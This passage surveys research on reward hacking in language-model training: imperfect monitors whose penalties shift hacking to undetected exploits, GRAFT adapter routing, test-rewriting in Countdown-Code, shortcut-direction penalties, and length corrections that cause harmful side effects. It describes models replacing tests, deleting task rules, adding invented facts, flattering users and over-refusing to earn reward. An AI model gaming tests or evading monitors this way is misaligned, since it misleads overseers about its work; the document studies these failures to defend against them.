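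A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it suppressed hacking. The team also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A real monitor repeatedly misses the same kinds of response, so a policy can learn to produce them, but it can't learn to exploit random errors.

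Even random monitor errors matter when honest attempts rarely succeed. In this environment, a program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and the penalty for being flagged was 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the average penalty from false alarms. If honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, they also average 0.8, and the incentive to be honest disappears. So a monitor that is good enough for easy problems can be too weak for hard ones. Difficulty mattered even without a monitor, as all runs learned to hack on the hardest set of problems but only 60% did on the easiest.

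Wong and colleagues found less hacking when the monitor's penalty had more influence on the reward, but at the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended with models that solved fewer than half as many problems as before training. In a medical chat environment, combining easier problems and more sensitive monitors with either discarding episodes or a better judge reduced sycophancy to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, where the exploit was to add invented facts, a better judge suppressed hacking completely, but the probe reduced it by only 9 points.

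### A monitor that catches everything

Penalties are much more dependable if the monitor can recognize every exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where this is possible. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them arithmetically to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It returns a solution file and a test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the solution passes the returned test, and the true reward is 1 if it solves the original problem. The model can earn the proxy reward without solving the original problem only by altering the test or the problem, so comparing the files with the originals reveals every hack.

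Only two of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to use these exploits. Khalifa and colleagues then added an earlier stage of supervised training on about 15,600 solutions written by an OpenAI model, roughly 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. After both stages, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had not previously hacked did so on 96% of problems.

Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all kept hacking below 20% on that model, while the true reward recovered and continued to rise. Even with the largest penalty, a hack still earned 0.25, more than the 0 for a wrong answer, so the penalty only had to make a hack earn less than an honest solution. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the penalty also reduced hacks from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

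Discarding worked even better when done before reinforcement learning. Removing the contaminated 1.2% from the supervised data kept hacking near zero afterwards and gave the highest true reward of any method, about 0.78. Supervised examples are fixed, so once the hacks are removed, the model has none to copy. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses, and any hacks the monitor misses can become more common. Early filtering requires checking every example against the true answer, but only once.

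### Training a part of the model that will be removed

Real monitors rarely detect every exploit. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to use such imperfect monitors, called gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT). Responses that the monitor flags still train the model, but they change only an adapter that the developer later removes. Alex Cloud, one of GRAFT's developers, and others introduced gradient routing in 2024, but they had tried it in reinforcement learning only with a tiny network in a five-by-five gridworld.

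GRAFT has five steps.

1. Freeze the original model and add two adapters to every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn wanted behaviour, and the forget adapter is meant to learn unwanted behaviour.

2. Generate responses with both adapters switched on, and give each response its ordinary proxy reward.

3. Let each unflagged response update both adapters. Let each flagged response update only the forget adapter, at double strength.

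4. At the same time, train the retain adapter alone in an anchor environment, which is a similar task without the loophole.

5. After training, remove the forget adapter.

The monitor never changes a reward, so the model gains no advantage from hacking in ways that the monitor misses. The double strength in step 3 preserves this. If flagged hacks updated one adapter at normal strength and the other not at all, the whole model would learn them more slowly than missed hacks, and the monitor would in effect penalize the hacks it flags.

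The anchor environment is needed because the first three steps never test the retain adapter by itself, which is how the developer will use it.

GRAFT also calculates the advantage differently. It subtracts the average reward of only the unflagged responses, but still divides by the standard deviation of the whole group's rewards. In the group of four above, the unflagged rewards are 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.67, and the standard deviation of all four rewards is 0.43. The honest correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.67) / 0.43 = 0.77.

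| Response | Effect on the retain adapter | Effect on the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Honest and wrong | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| Hack that the monitor flags | 0 | +1.54 |
| Hack that the monitor misses | +0.77 | +0.77 |

The effects on the retain adapter sum to zero, as in an ordinary GRPO group. With the usual average, they would sum to less than zero because flagged hacks tend to have high rewards, and Ward and colleagues found that this made the retain adapter unstable. Common optimizers rescale each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients. This would undo the doubling, so GRAFT measures that size as if no routing had taken place.

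In this one update, the missed hack strengthens the retain adapter as much as the honest answer does. If GRAFT protects against missed hacks, the protection has to come from how the two adapters develop over many updates.

(The adapters are small added networks and not the low-rank kind. Two low-rank corrections to the same matrix receive similar gradients from every unflagged response, and in the team's tests they separated the behaviours less well.)

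### A monitor that recognizes one exploit in three

The main experiment used *Countdown-Code* and the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, which had already had supervised training on the same contaminated solutions. On every problem, the model could use three exploits: replace the test with one that always passed, delete the rule that each number must be used exactly once, or substitute an easier problem. The monitor detected only the replaced tests. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked on 4.7% of problems.

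Without intervention, the model learned to replace the test on most problems. A penalty eliminated this behavior, but the model then learned to delete the number rule on about 26% of problems. The size of the penalty made little difference. The hacking had clearly relocated, and a developer with only this monitor would not have noticed. When Ward and colleagues chose the best baseline using only the proxy reward and the monitor's flags, they got a penalized model that hacked on 28% of problems.

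With GRAFT, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of problems while both adapters were active. Removing the forget adapter reduced all three kinds of hacking to nearly zero. On a version of the task with no loopholes, the model without this adapter solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before reinforcement learning. These results are averages over eight runs of GRAFT and three of each alternative.

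These results differ from those of Khalifa and colleagues because the monitors covered different shares of the exploits. In nearly the same environment, a penalty reduced hacking when the monitor covered every exploit, but shifted hacking to the other exploits when the monitor covered only one of three. A developer who cannot list the exploits cannot know which result to expect.

Further comparisons isolate the effect of routing. Training both adapters on everything and then removing one gave the same honest performance as GRAFT but left hacking at about 22%. Training only on the anchor environment's LeetCode programming problems did not teach hacking but barely improved performance on the arithmetic task. Leaving out the anchor updates made no significant difference here, although it mattered in other environments.

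The strongest alternative was inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the exploit, then removes it afterward, hoping the model will hack only when the instruction is present. In the main experiment, this reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and honest performance was lower than with GRAFT. When half of the problems had no loophole, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both measures. Results elsewhere were mixed. Khalifa and colleagues found that it suppressed hacking but also held back the true reward for much of training, and in the early experiments on redefined tests, some runs hacked nearly as much after the instruction was removed. Inoculation prompting does not need a monitor during training, but someone has to know enough about the exploit to write the instruction.

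### Smaller and larger models

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six toy environments. In one, the model answers questions about household objects. On questions about colour, it earns an extra 0.1 for each of four emphatic words, such as "actually", and the monitor recognizes three of the four. A penalty taught the model to consistently use the word the monitor misses. Across the six environments, both penalties and discarding left high rates of hacks that the monitor missed. GRAFT had the lowest rate of hacking and still improved on the original model's honest performance.

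These environments had no separate anchor task, so the retain adapter trained alone on the same task, with a penalty for flagged responses. This version of GRAFT therefore still uses a small amount of the penalty training it is meant to replace. Without the updates to the retain adapter alone, honest performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third.

GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty even when the monitor flagged only a random half, quarter or tenth of the exploits it could detect, though honest performance was often lower.

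The largest test used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen3-32B on records of agents doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking, but the training algorithm received labels for only a fifth of the hacks. The team then tested each model on 99 new tasks, once with ordinary instructions and once with a prompt that told the model to cheat.

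When told to cheat, the GRAFT model never did. The untrained model cheated on about 30% of tasks, and so did a model trained on data from which every hack had been removed. With the two adapters but no routing, the rate was about 80%. (A model that ignores an instruction isn't necessarily better. The prompt serves here as a test of how deeply each method suppressed the behaviour.)

Under ordinary instructions, the result was much less clear. With most methods, the model cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. It cheated more often with two methods, one of which was discarding only the labelled hacks. The version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

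### Why missed exploits might not be learned

Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations for GRAFT's effect on exploits that the monitor never flags.

The model may stop trying other exploits once it earns a high reward from one that the monitor recognizes, because switching would not increase its reward. This explanation fits the arithmetic experiment, where the other two exploits never spread even while both adapters were active. It cannot explain the supervised experiment, in which the training examples were fixed, or the toy environments in which the model continued throughout training to produce hacks that the monitor missed.

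Missed hacks may also cause smaller updates. Reinforcing a response changes the parameters less when the model already assigns it a high probability. If the forget adapter has made hacking in general more likely, reinforcing a missed hack changes the retain adapter little. Ward and colleagues call this inoculation, after inoculation prompting, which is thought to work similarly.

The remaining possibility is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update. If that adapter already contains features useful for hacking, a missed hack may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. The evidence for this is weak, since gradient sizes did not clearly differ between the adapters in exploratory tests.

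Inoculation and absorption both require the forget adapter to learn something broader than the flagged exploit, and sometimes it did. On LeetCode problems presented in the same two-file format, the model with both adapters hacked 39.6% of the time. It mostly did so by writing the expected answers into its program, which it had never had the chance to do during training. Removing the forget adapter reduced the hacking rate to 9.9%, slightly below the 11.5% measured before reinforcement learning. But in four of five formats that differed more from the training format, the forget adapter hardly increased hacking, and removing it lowered honest performance by 3 to 7 points.

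### When routing fails

GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, so it cannot help a model that has stopped producing honest answers. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to copy the unsorted list on every problem. No honest attempts remained for training to reinforce, so the retain adapter learned nothing useful. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile on some problems.

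Removing the forget adapter can also remove skills, because honest responses update both adapters and nothing forces the skills learned from them into the retain adapter. This may be one reason honest performance was often lower under GRAFT than with a penalty.

A more serious failure is that the model can still hack after the removal. In an addition task with the same four emphatic words, the monitor detected one word and missed the other three. When the team swapped the detected and missed words, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. Similar swaps made little difference in two other environments. Protection therefore depends on which exploits the monitor detects as well as how many, and a developer cannot measure this effect without knowing which exploits the monitor misses.

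Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors in which penalties were known to cause relocation, so their results do not show how often penalties fail in practice. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with fixed blind spots. They did not test GRAFT with a language model judge, which makes less regular mistakes. They suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

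### Hacking that fades and returns

A model that stops hacking early in training can resume later. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Both models tried to do so from the start, but their rewritten tests still checked the programs, and the models' own programs failed them. After about ten steps, the models turned to honest attempts, so a check at step 20 would have found little hacking. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting tests, this time with versions their programs could not fail, and hacking became dominant. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

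The hacking returned because honest attempts earned too little. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini, the more capable of the two models, never returned to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. The same problem could affect any method that discards episodes, because a monitor that mistakenly discards honest successes also reduces the reward for honest work.

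Their remedy is called Advantage Modification. From pairs of sentences about taking or avoiding shortcuts, none of them about programming, they extracted a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the idea of a shortcut. During training, each response gets a score along this direction. If the score is z standard deviations above the group's average, the more successful version of the method multiplies the reward by

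1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)) .

Responses that score below average keep their full reward.

At the strength Wu and Tang chose, α = 2, this is a penalty, although they describe it as a discount. A successful hack in their environment earns 3.5. If z is 1, α = 1 reduces that reward to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. With α = 2, the reward becomes −1.6. This probably explains why hacking by Phi-4-mini fell from 84% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

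| Method | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The method also recovered most of the honest performance. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems, compared with 1.2% without an intervention and 15.2% when it trained without access to the tests. Two Qwen models showed similar reductions, from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%.

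A policy might learn to lower its shortcut score while still using the shortcut. Wu and Tang found that the direction hardly moved during training, but they checked this in models trained without the penalty. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, activations did shift when a probe supplied the penalty, so a direction's stability under ordinary training is only weak evidence that it would remain stable under the penalty.

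### Routing without labelled hacks

In 2026, an independent researcher with a single graphics card tested whether a direction in the activations could replace the monitor in gradient routing, using the redefined-test loophole. When the model wrote its own hacks, none of the directions identified them accurately enough to use for routing. The method had seemed to work perfectly in an earlier experiment, but a direction extracted from sentences about vampires and werewolves worked just as well there, because the hacks had come from a different model and almost any difference in meaning could separate them from the rest.

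The researcher then dropped routing and used the direction only to set the starting values of two adapters, one leaning towards hacking and one away from it. After training, 52.9% of responses showed hacking with both adapters active. Removing the adapter that leaned towards hacking reduced this to 19.5%. However, a control with the starting values reversed ended at about 22%, so most of the reduction may have come from removing half of the trained parameters rather than from the direction. The evaluation used only 32 problems.

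### Judging an experience by what it would teach

The filter of Opryshko and colleagues evaluates individual moves by their likely effect on the policy, whereas a monitor evaluates an episode by its appearance. The filter therefore does not need to recognize a hack. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the filter reached about the same true performance as agents trained on the true reward.

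In one of the gridworlds, an agent should push a box up, but a faulty tile gives a bonus that encourages it to push the box down. The filter rejected experiences of the bonus because an agent trained on them would neglect the box. In a variant where the agent could collect the bonus and still push the box up, the filter accepted all such experiences.

Discarding rejected experiences worked better here than penalizing them, the reverse of the early result with language models. When the team kept these experiences and gave them a large negative reward, the filter became less reliable. The penalized experiences stayed in the training data, so they taught agents in later simulations to avoid the exploit. A simulated agent trained on a new example of the exploit then behaved like one trained without it, and the filter could not detect that the example was harmful. This disadvantage of penalties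 is specific to a method that simulates what the agent would learn.

Two versions that needed less computation failed. Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, since one update barely changes behaviour. Rejecting every experience with a surprising reward blocked the exploits but also real discoveries, so the agent never reached the best performance. The full method made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

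Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the filter's estimate of a policy's return is always within ε of the true return, the filter rejects any experience that would lower the simulated policy's true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. This is because each of the two estimates being compared is wrong by at most ε, so the difference between them is wrong by at most 2ε.

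Such an estimate is hard to obtain, because having one is close to knowing the true reward. The filter learns it from initial data free of hacking, and much of the benefit came from that data. In five of the seven tasks, an agent trained without the filter, using a frozen reward model learned from the same data, did as well as one trained on the true reward. The filter improved results where the frozen reward model contained errors.

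Clean initial data does not help if the flaw is part of the ordinary reward. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled endlessly to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. Those items earn points in normal play too, so the filter would learn to score them highly and would admit the experiences that teach the agent to circle.

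## Removing a feature from the reward: proof, experiment and survey

A designer who has noticed the flaw in the boat-racing game can simply stop counting the bonus items. Designers of language models do something similar when they find that a reward favours long, flattering or heavily formatted answers. They restrict the reward's input so that it no longer responds to that one feature, and leave the rest alone.

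Most work on removing a feature from the reward concerns response length. Human raters tend to prefer longer responses, reward models learn this preference, and policies trained against those models then produce longer responses that are no better.

### Ways to take a feature out

The simplest method charges the policy for every token. The policy trains on

r − αn ,

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens in the response and α is the strength of the penalty. A designer can also estimate how much of the score comes from length and subtract that amount. Huang and colleagues did this in 2025 by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracting the curve. *One Bias After Another* (2026) makes the correction inside the reward model. It compares the model's internal activations for long and short responses to the same prompt, takes the average difference as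 the direction for length, and removes that direction before the model computes its score. On an older reward model with a strong length bias, this reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Papadatos and Freedman had used a similar probe against sycophancy in 2024.

*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality while the reward model is still learning. A reward model normally ends in a layer that produces one number. ODIN's final layer produces two, a quality score and a length score, and training makes their sum predict which of two responses people preferred. Training also minimizes

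|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length) ,

which reaches its lowest value, −1, when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. The designer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Because the language models that judge responses tend to favour long ones, *ODIN* compared policies at equal length. Its policies scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs had a length penalty and more tuning. Two later re-implementations had less favourable results. In one, a judge preferred ODIN's policy in 28% of comparisons and an uncorrected policy in 31%, though ODIN's answers were also shorter. In the other, ODIN's policy did worse than the model it started from, so the re-implementation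 may have failed.

Newer methods try to cover more features or more complicated relationships. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) argues that earlier methods handle only one bias or only linear correlations, and uses information theory to go beyond both limits. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons for five features chosen in advance, including length, exclamation marks and bold text, and says the method may not work for other features.

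All these methods can make a reward insensitive to a feature, but that does not determine how a policy trained on the edited reward will behave.

### Reliance on a feature, and where to measure it

Lamparth and colleagues turn this concern into a theory. Their starting point is the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses on which a designer checks a reward before training. Choose some features, such as length and confidence, and find the weights g₁, g₂, … for which g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … comes closest to the reward on those responses, by least squares. Each weight is the reward's linear reliance on that feature. In matrix form,

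g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR] ,

where Φ is the column of feature values, R is the proxy reward and E is the average over the audit distribution.

To remove feature i, subtract its fitted contribution:

R′ = R − gᵢφᵢ .

This operation is called a projection. On the audit distribution, it makes the reward's reliance on feature i exactly zero and leaves its reliance on every other feature unchanged. In the earlier example of three answers, deleting 0.5 × length was a projection, and the remaining reliance of 0.4 on confidence made the confident answer win.

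Training, however, depends on the policy-induced distribution, meaning the responses the policy produces after training on the reward, and the reward's reliance on a feature can be different there. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the reward contained both length and the square of length. Its reliance on length was 1.0 on an audit set of typical responses and −1.4 on a set of much shorter ones. Subtracting the first estimate lowered the true reward after training by 0.10, while subtracting the second raised it by 0.14.

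Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, but the trained policy's probabilities imply a reward. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that this implied reward was only weakly correlated with length on the original preference data, but substantially correlated with it on the policy's own responses. Even with a length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implied reward in 11 of 12 settings.

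### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify an edit's effect by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the edited reward. They check whether the true reward or the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it carries no information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
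|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Substitution is close to relocation but broader, because it includes cases where the other spurious feature becomes less common.

Overcorrection can happen because the designer subtracted too much, or because the feature was useful. A designer can test which by applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction gives a higher true reward than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the correction probably removed real information about quality. Length often carries such information. Bu and colleagues reported in 2025 that two ways of removing length, one similar to ODIN, more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

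A length reward can overcorrect even when it applies only to correct answers. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the language model Metis-1.6, analyses a scheme that gives 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct one, and 1 − λ for a longer correct answer. If a fraction p of the group is correct and a fraction q of the correct answers is short, every long correct answer has a negative advantage when

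p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q)) .

With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. In a group of eight answers, with three short and correct, three long and correct, and two wrong, the average reward is 4.5/8 = 0.56. A long correct answer earns only 0.5, so it becomes less likely. The policy learns to avoid long derivations most consistently on the problems it usually solves. In one of the report's training runs, this affected every correct derivation longer than 1,240 tokens, and scores fell on a science test and a maths competition.

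### Why an audit cannot identify the outcome

The central theorem of Lamparth and colleagues is that no score a designer could compute on the audit distribution can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates and linear reliance, and it holds even if the designer knows the true reward of every response in the audit.

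We can prove this by finding four situations that look identical in the audit but turn out differently after training. Each response has a length, a confidence and a quality, all measured on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is quality, the proxy is length + confidence + quality, and the edited proxy is confidence + quality. In the audit, the three features are independent. The situations differ only in the reference model from which training starts, where the features may be correlated.

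If the features are normally distributed, training with a KL penalty of strength β raises each feature's average by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features, divided by β. Take β = 1 and suppose that confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Average confidence then rises by 1 plus its correlation with length under the full proxy, and by 1 under the edited proxy. The edit therefore lowers average confidence by its correlation with length, or raises it if that correlation is negative. The same calculation applies to quality.

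| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect of the edit on confidence | Effect of the edit on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rewards and the audit responses are the same in every row, so any score computed from them must be the same too. (The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and the other spurious feature, which makes that feature fall in the case of substitution. Reversing the sign, as in this table, leaves the argument intact and gives a case of relocation.)

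The result in the third row can arise when a model's longer answers tend to contain more hedging. A reward for length then indirectly rewards hedging, which partly offsets the reward for confidence. Removing length from the reward removes this offset, so confidence increases.

The theorem shows only that all four outcomes are possible, not how often each occurs. It also assumes that the audit distribution differs from the distribution of the reference model's responses. If designers audit responses from the reference model and know β, they can weight each response by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces responses that the reference model rarely produces.

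Despite the theorem, an audit can help a designer choose between reward models, though it doesn't guarantee the result. In 2025, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and optimized policies against them. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the resulting policies under best-of-n sampling, and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

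Rankings also don't reflect changes in the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward keeps the responses in the same order but has the same effect on training as halving the KL coefficient β. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so the edit can alter the policy partly by making the KL penalty relatively stronger or weaker. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread before and after the edit.

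### Measurements that are sufficient

The matching positive theorem shows that a designer can identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and every other spurious feature on responses from both trained policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by those same measurements. The sign of the change in true reward determines the row in the table of outcomes, and any change in another spurious feature determines the column.

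Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a real test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. Removing several features at once does not solve this, because the policy may exploit one that was not removed. Averages can also hide changes. For example, average confidence might stay the same if half of a policy's answers became overconfident and the other half too hesitant.

Their practical advice is less demanding. A designer should run best-of-n sampling or train briefly with at least two reference models, and report length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

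### A length penalty in training

To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty of λ for every 100 tokens. They tested λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and trained rank-32 adapters rather than the whole model.

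They then tested the policies on factual questions from MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which requires the model to write its own answer. On TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct. They measured sycophancy by how often the model abandoned a correct answer after a user questioned it.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
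| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. At λ = 8, the policy was more confident and more often wrong. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct, with the score for this falling from 0.72 to 0.65 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Training without the penalty caused none of this damage, so the penalty was responsible. The penalty would have looked successful if only length and MMLU had been checked. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

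The fall in accuracy is clearer than the rise in confidence. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that increase came from the fall in accuracy. The accuracy of the λ = 8 policies was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because confidence rose as well, but they did not test whether the reward favoured confidence more strongly on the trained policy's responses. Part of the accuracy loss could be overcorrection, if the policy became less accurate because it wrote less.

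The penalty at λ = 8 was also stronger than the problem required. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, though a 256-token cap limited how much they could grow, and TriviaQA accuracy had not fallen. With λ = 4, responses returned to about their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The harm came from shortening responses well below their original length.

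The proposed mechanism is nevertheless plausible. Other researchers have found that models tend to write longer answers when they are uncertain, and that reward models score otherwise identical responses higher when they state greater confidence. Penalizing length would then discourage hedging, as in the third row of the theorem's example. A policy might also exploit many other features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same Skywork model in 2026, testing 17 suspicious features, and found ten that the reward model favoured and a stronger judge disliked. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

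Other training runs provide suggestive evidence. Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty to three larger models in 2025 and found that quality still declined late in training. The remaining reward hacking took the form of excessive refusals. They did not compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalized policy, so it is unclear whether the penalty increased refusals. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports a milder side effect, in which a length penalty taught models to prefer shorter grammatical constructions. This preference extended to similar constructions that had not appeared in training, but seldom to more distant ones.

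The end-to-end result comes from one small policy, one reward model and one kind of penalty, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. It shows that removing a feature can cause harm that the usual checks miss, but not that it typically does.

### Two corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections, the curve fitted by Huang and colleagues and the activation probe from *One Bias After Another*. For each prompt, a small model wrote 64 answers and a reward model chose the best, first without a correction and then with each one. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and school maths problems from GSM8K.

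Subtracting the curve reduced the correlation between reward and length when answers to all prompts were pooled, as in the usual audit, but increased it among answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation matters more because the reward model chooses only between answers to the same prompt. Across the five reward models, the average absolute correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037 with prompts pooled. Within prompts, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K.

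For example, two answers to an easy question might have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two answers to a hard question have 500 and 600 words and both score 3. Only comparisons between answers to the same question matter, and length doesn't affect the score within either question. But a line fitted through all four points rises by about 0.47 for every 100 words, so subtracting it biases the reward toward the shorter answer to each question.

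The next table gives the results in percent. A win rate above 50 means that, after an adjustment for length, a judge preferred the answers chosen with the correction.

| Reward model | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe | Maths accuracy, no correction | Maths accuracy, curve | Maths accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50.4 | 54.4 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| Allen, 8B | 48.7 | 46.2 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
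| Skywork Llama, 8B | 50.1 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 48.2 | 51.7 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 51.2 | 51.8 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 |

Subtracting the curve significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two, always by less than two points. The probe helped four of the five models, but it produced the lowest win rate in the table, 46.2% with the Allen model. That model already gave slightly lower scores to longer answers within a prompt, so it had no bias toward length to remove.

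The comparison between the two corrections deserves some caution because Lamparth and Fein helped to develop the probe, and they ran the curve method at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues had reported better benchmark results at a higher one. Choosing the best of 64 answers is also only a rough substitute for training. Nobody measured other spurious features here, so the failures could be either overcorrection or substitution. We can be more confident that the pooled correlation, which looked excellent, did not predict which reward models would improve.

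*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides separate evidence from reinforcement learning. Its reward came from a learned critic whose training data included long responses that were wrong more often than short ones. With no correction for length, the policy shortened its responses by 35%. With the full correction, it lengthened them by 34%, until they reached the length limit set for training. The correction reversed the drift instead of stopping it because the reward still depended on length and the policy adapted to that dependence.

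### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from rewards or preference training, and none reported the evidence needed to certify success. Five showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the tests on five reward models just described. Twelve reported a higher true reward after training or best-of-n selection but did not track enough other features. The remaining 13 had no measurement that isolated the correction's effect on the true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

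A lack of evidence that a method succeeded does not show that it failed. The standard is also stricter than a developer may need, because a method that greatly improves answers but slightly changes another spurious feature counts as a contaminated success. The evidence for some of the five failures is also weak. In the DPO experiments of Park and colleagues, for example, a length penalty reduced the win rate from about 56% to 45% at one setting, but each setting had only one training run and the other settings showed no clear loss.

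Several methods from 2025 and 2026 produced good results after training:

- FiMi-RM, which learns a curved relationship between length and reward, raised length-adjusted win rates and shortened answers in all seven settings tested, including one with GRPO.

- CDA, which adds artificial preference pairs to the reward model's training data, raised the length-adjusted win rate after PPO from 19.0% to 37.2%, again with shorter answers.

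- RRM adds pairs in which one response answers a different prompt, so that the reward model cannot rely on features unrelated to the prompt. It raised the length-adjusted win rate after DPO from 33.5% to 52.5%.

- ALBM keeps a separate length score, as ODIN does, but learns when to use it instead of always discarding it. A judge preferred its policy to an uncorrected one in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 28%.

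*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* likewise reports that its length correction preserved or improved reasoning and knowledge in two Llama models trained with PPO.

These gains are large and varied enough to count against any claim that removing a feature generally makes policies worse. But most have no error estimates, and benchmark averages can miss a specific loss, as MMLU did in the length-penalty experiment.

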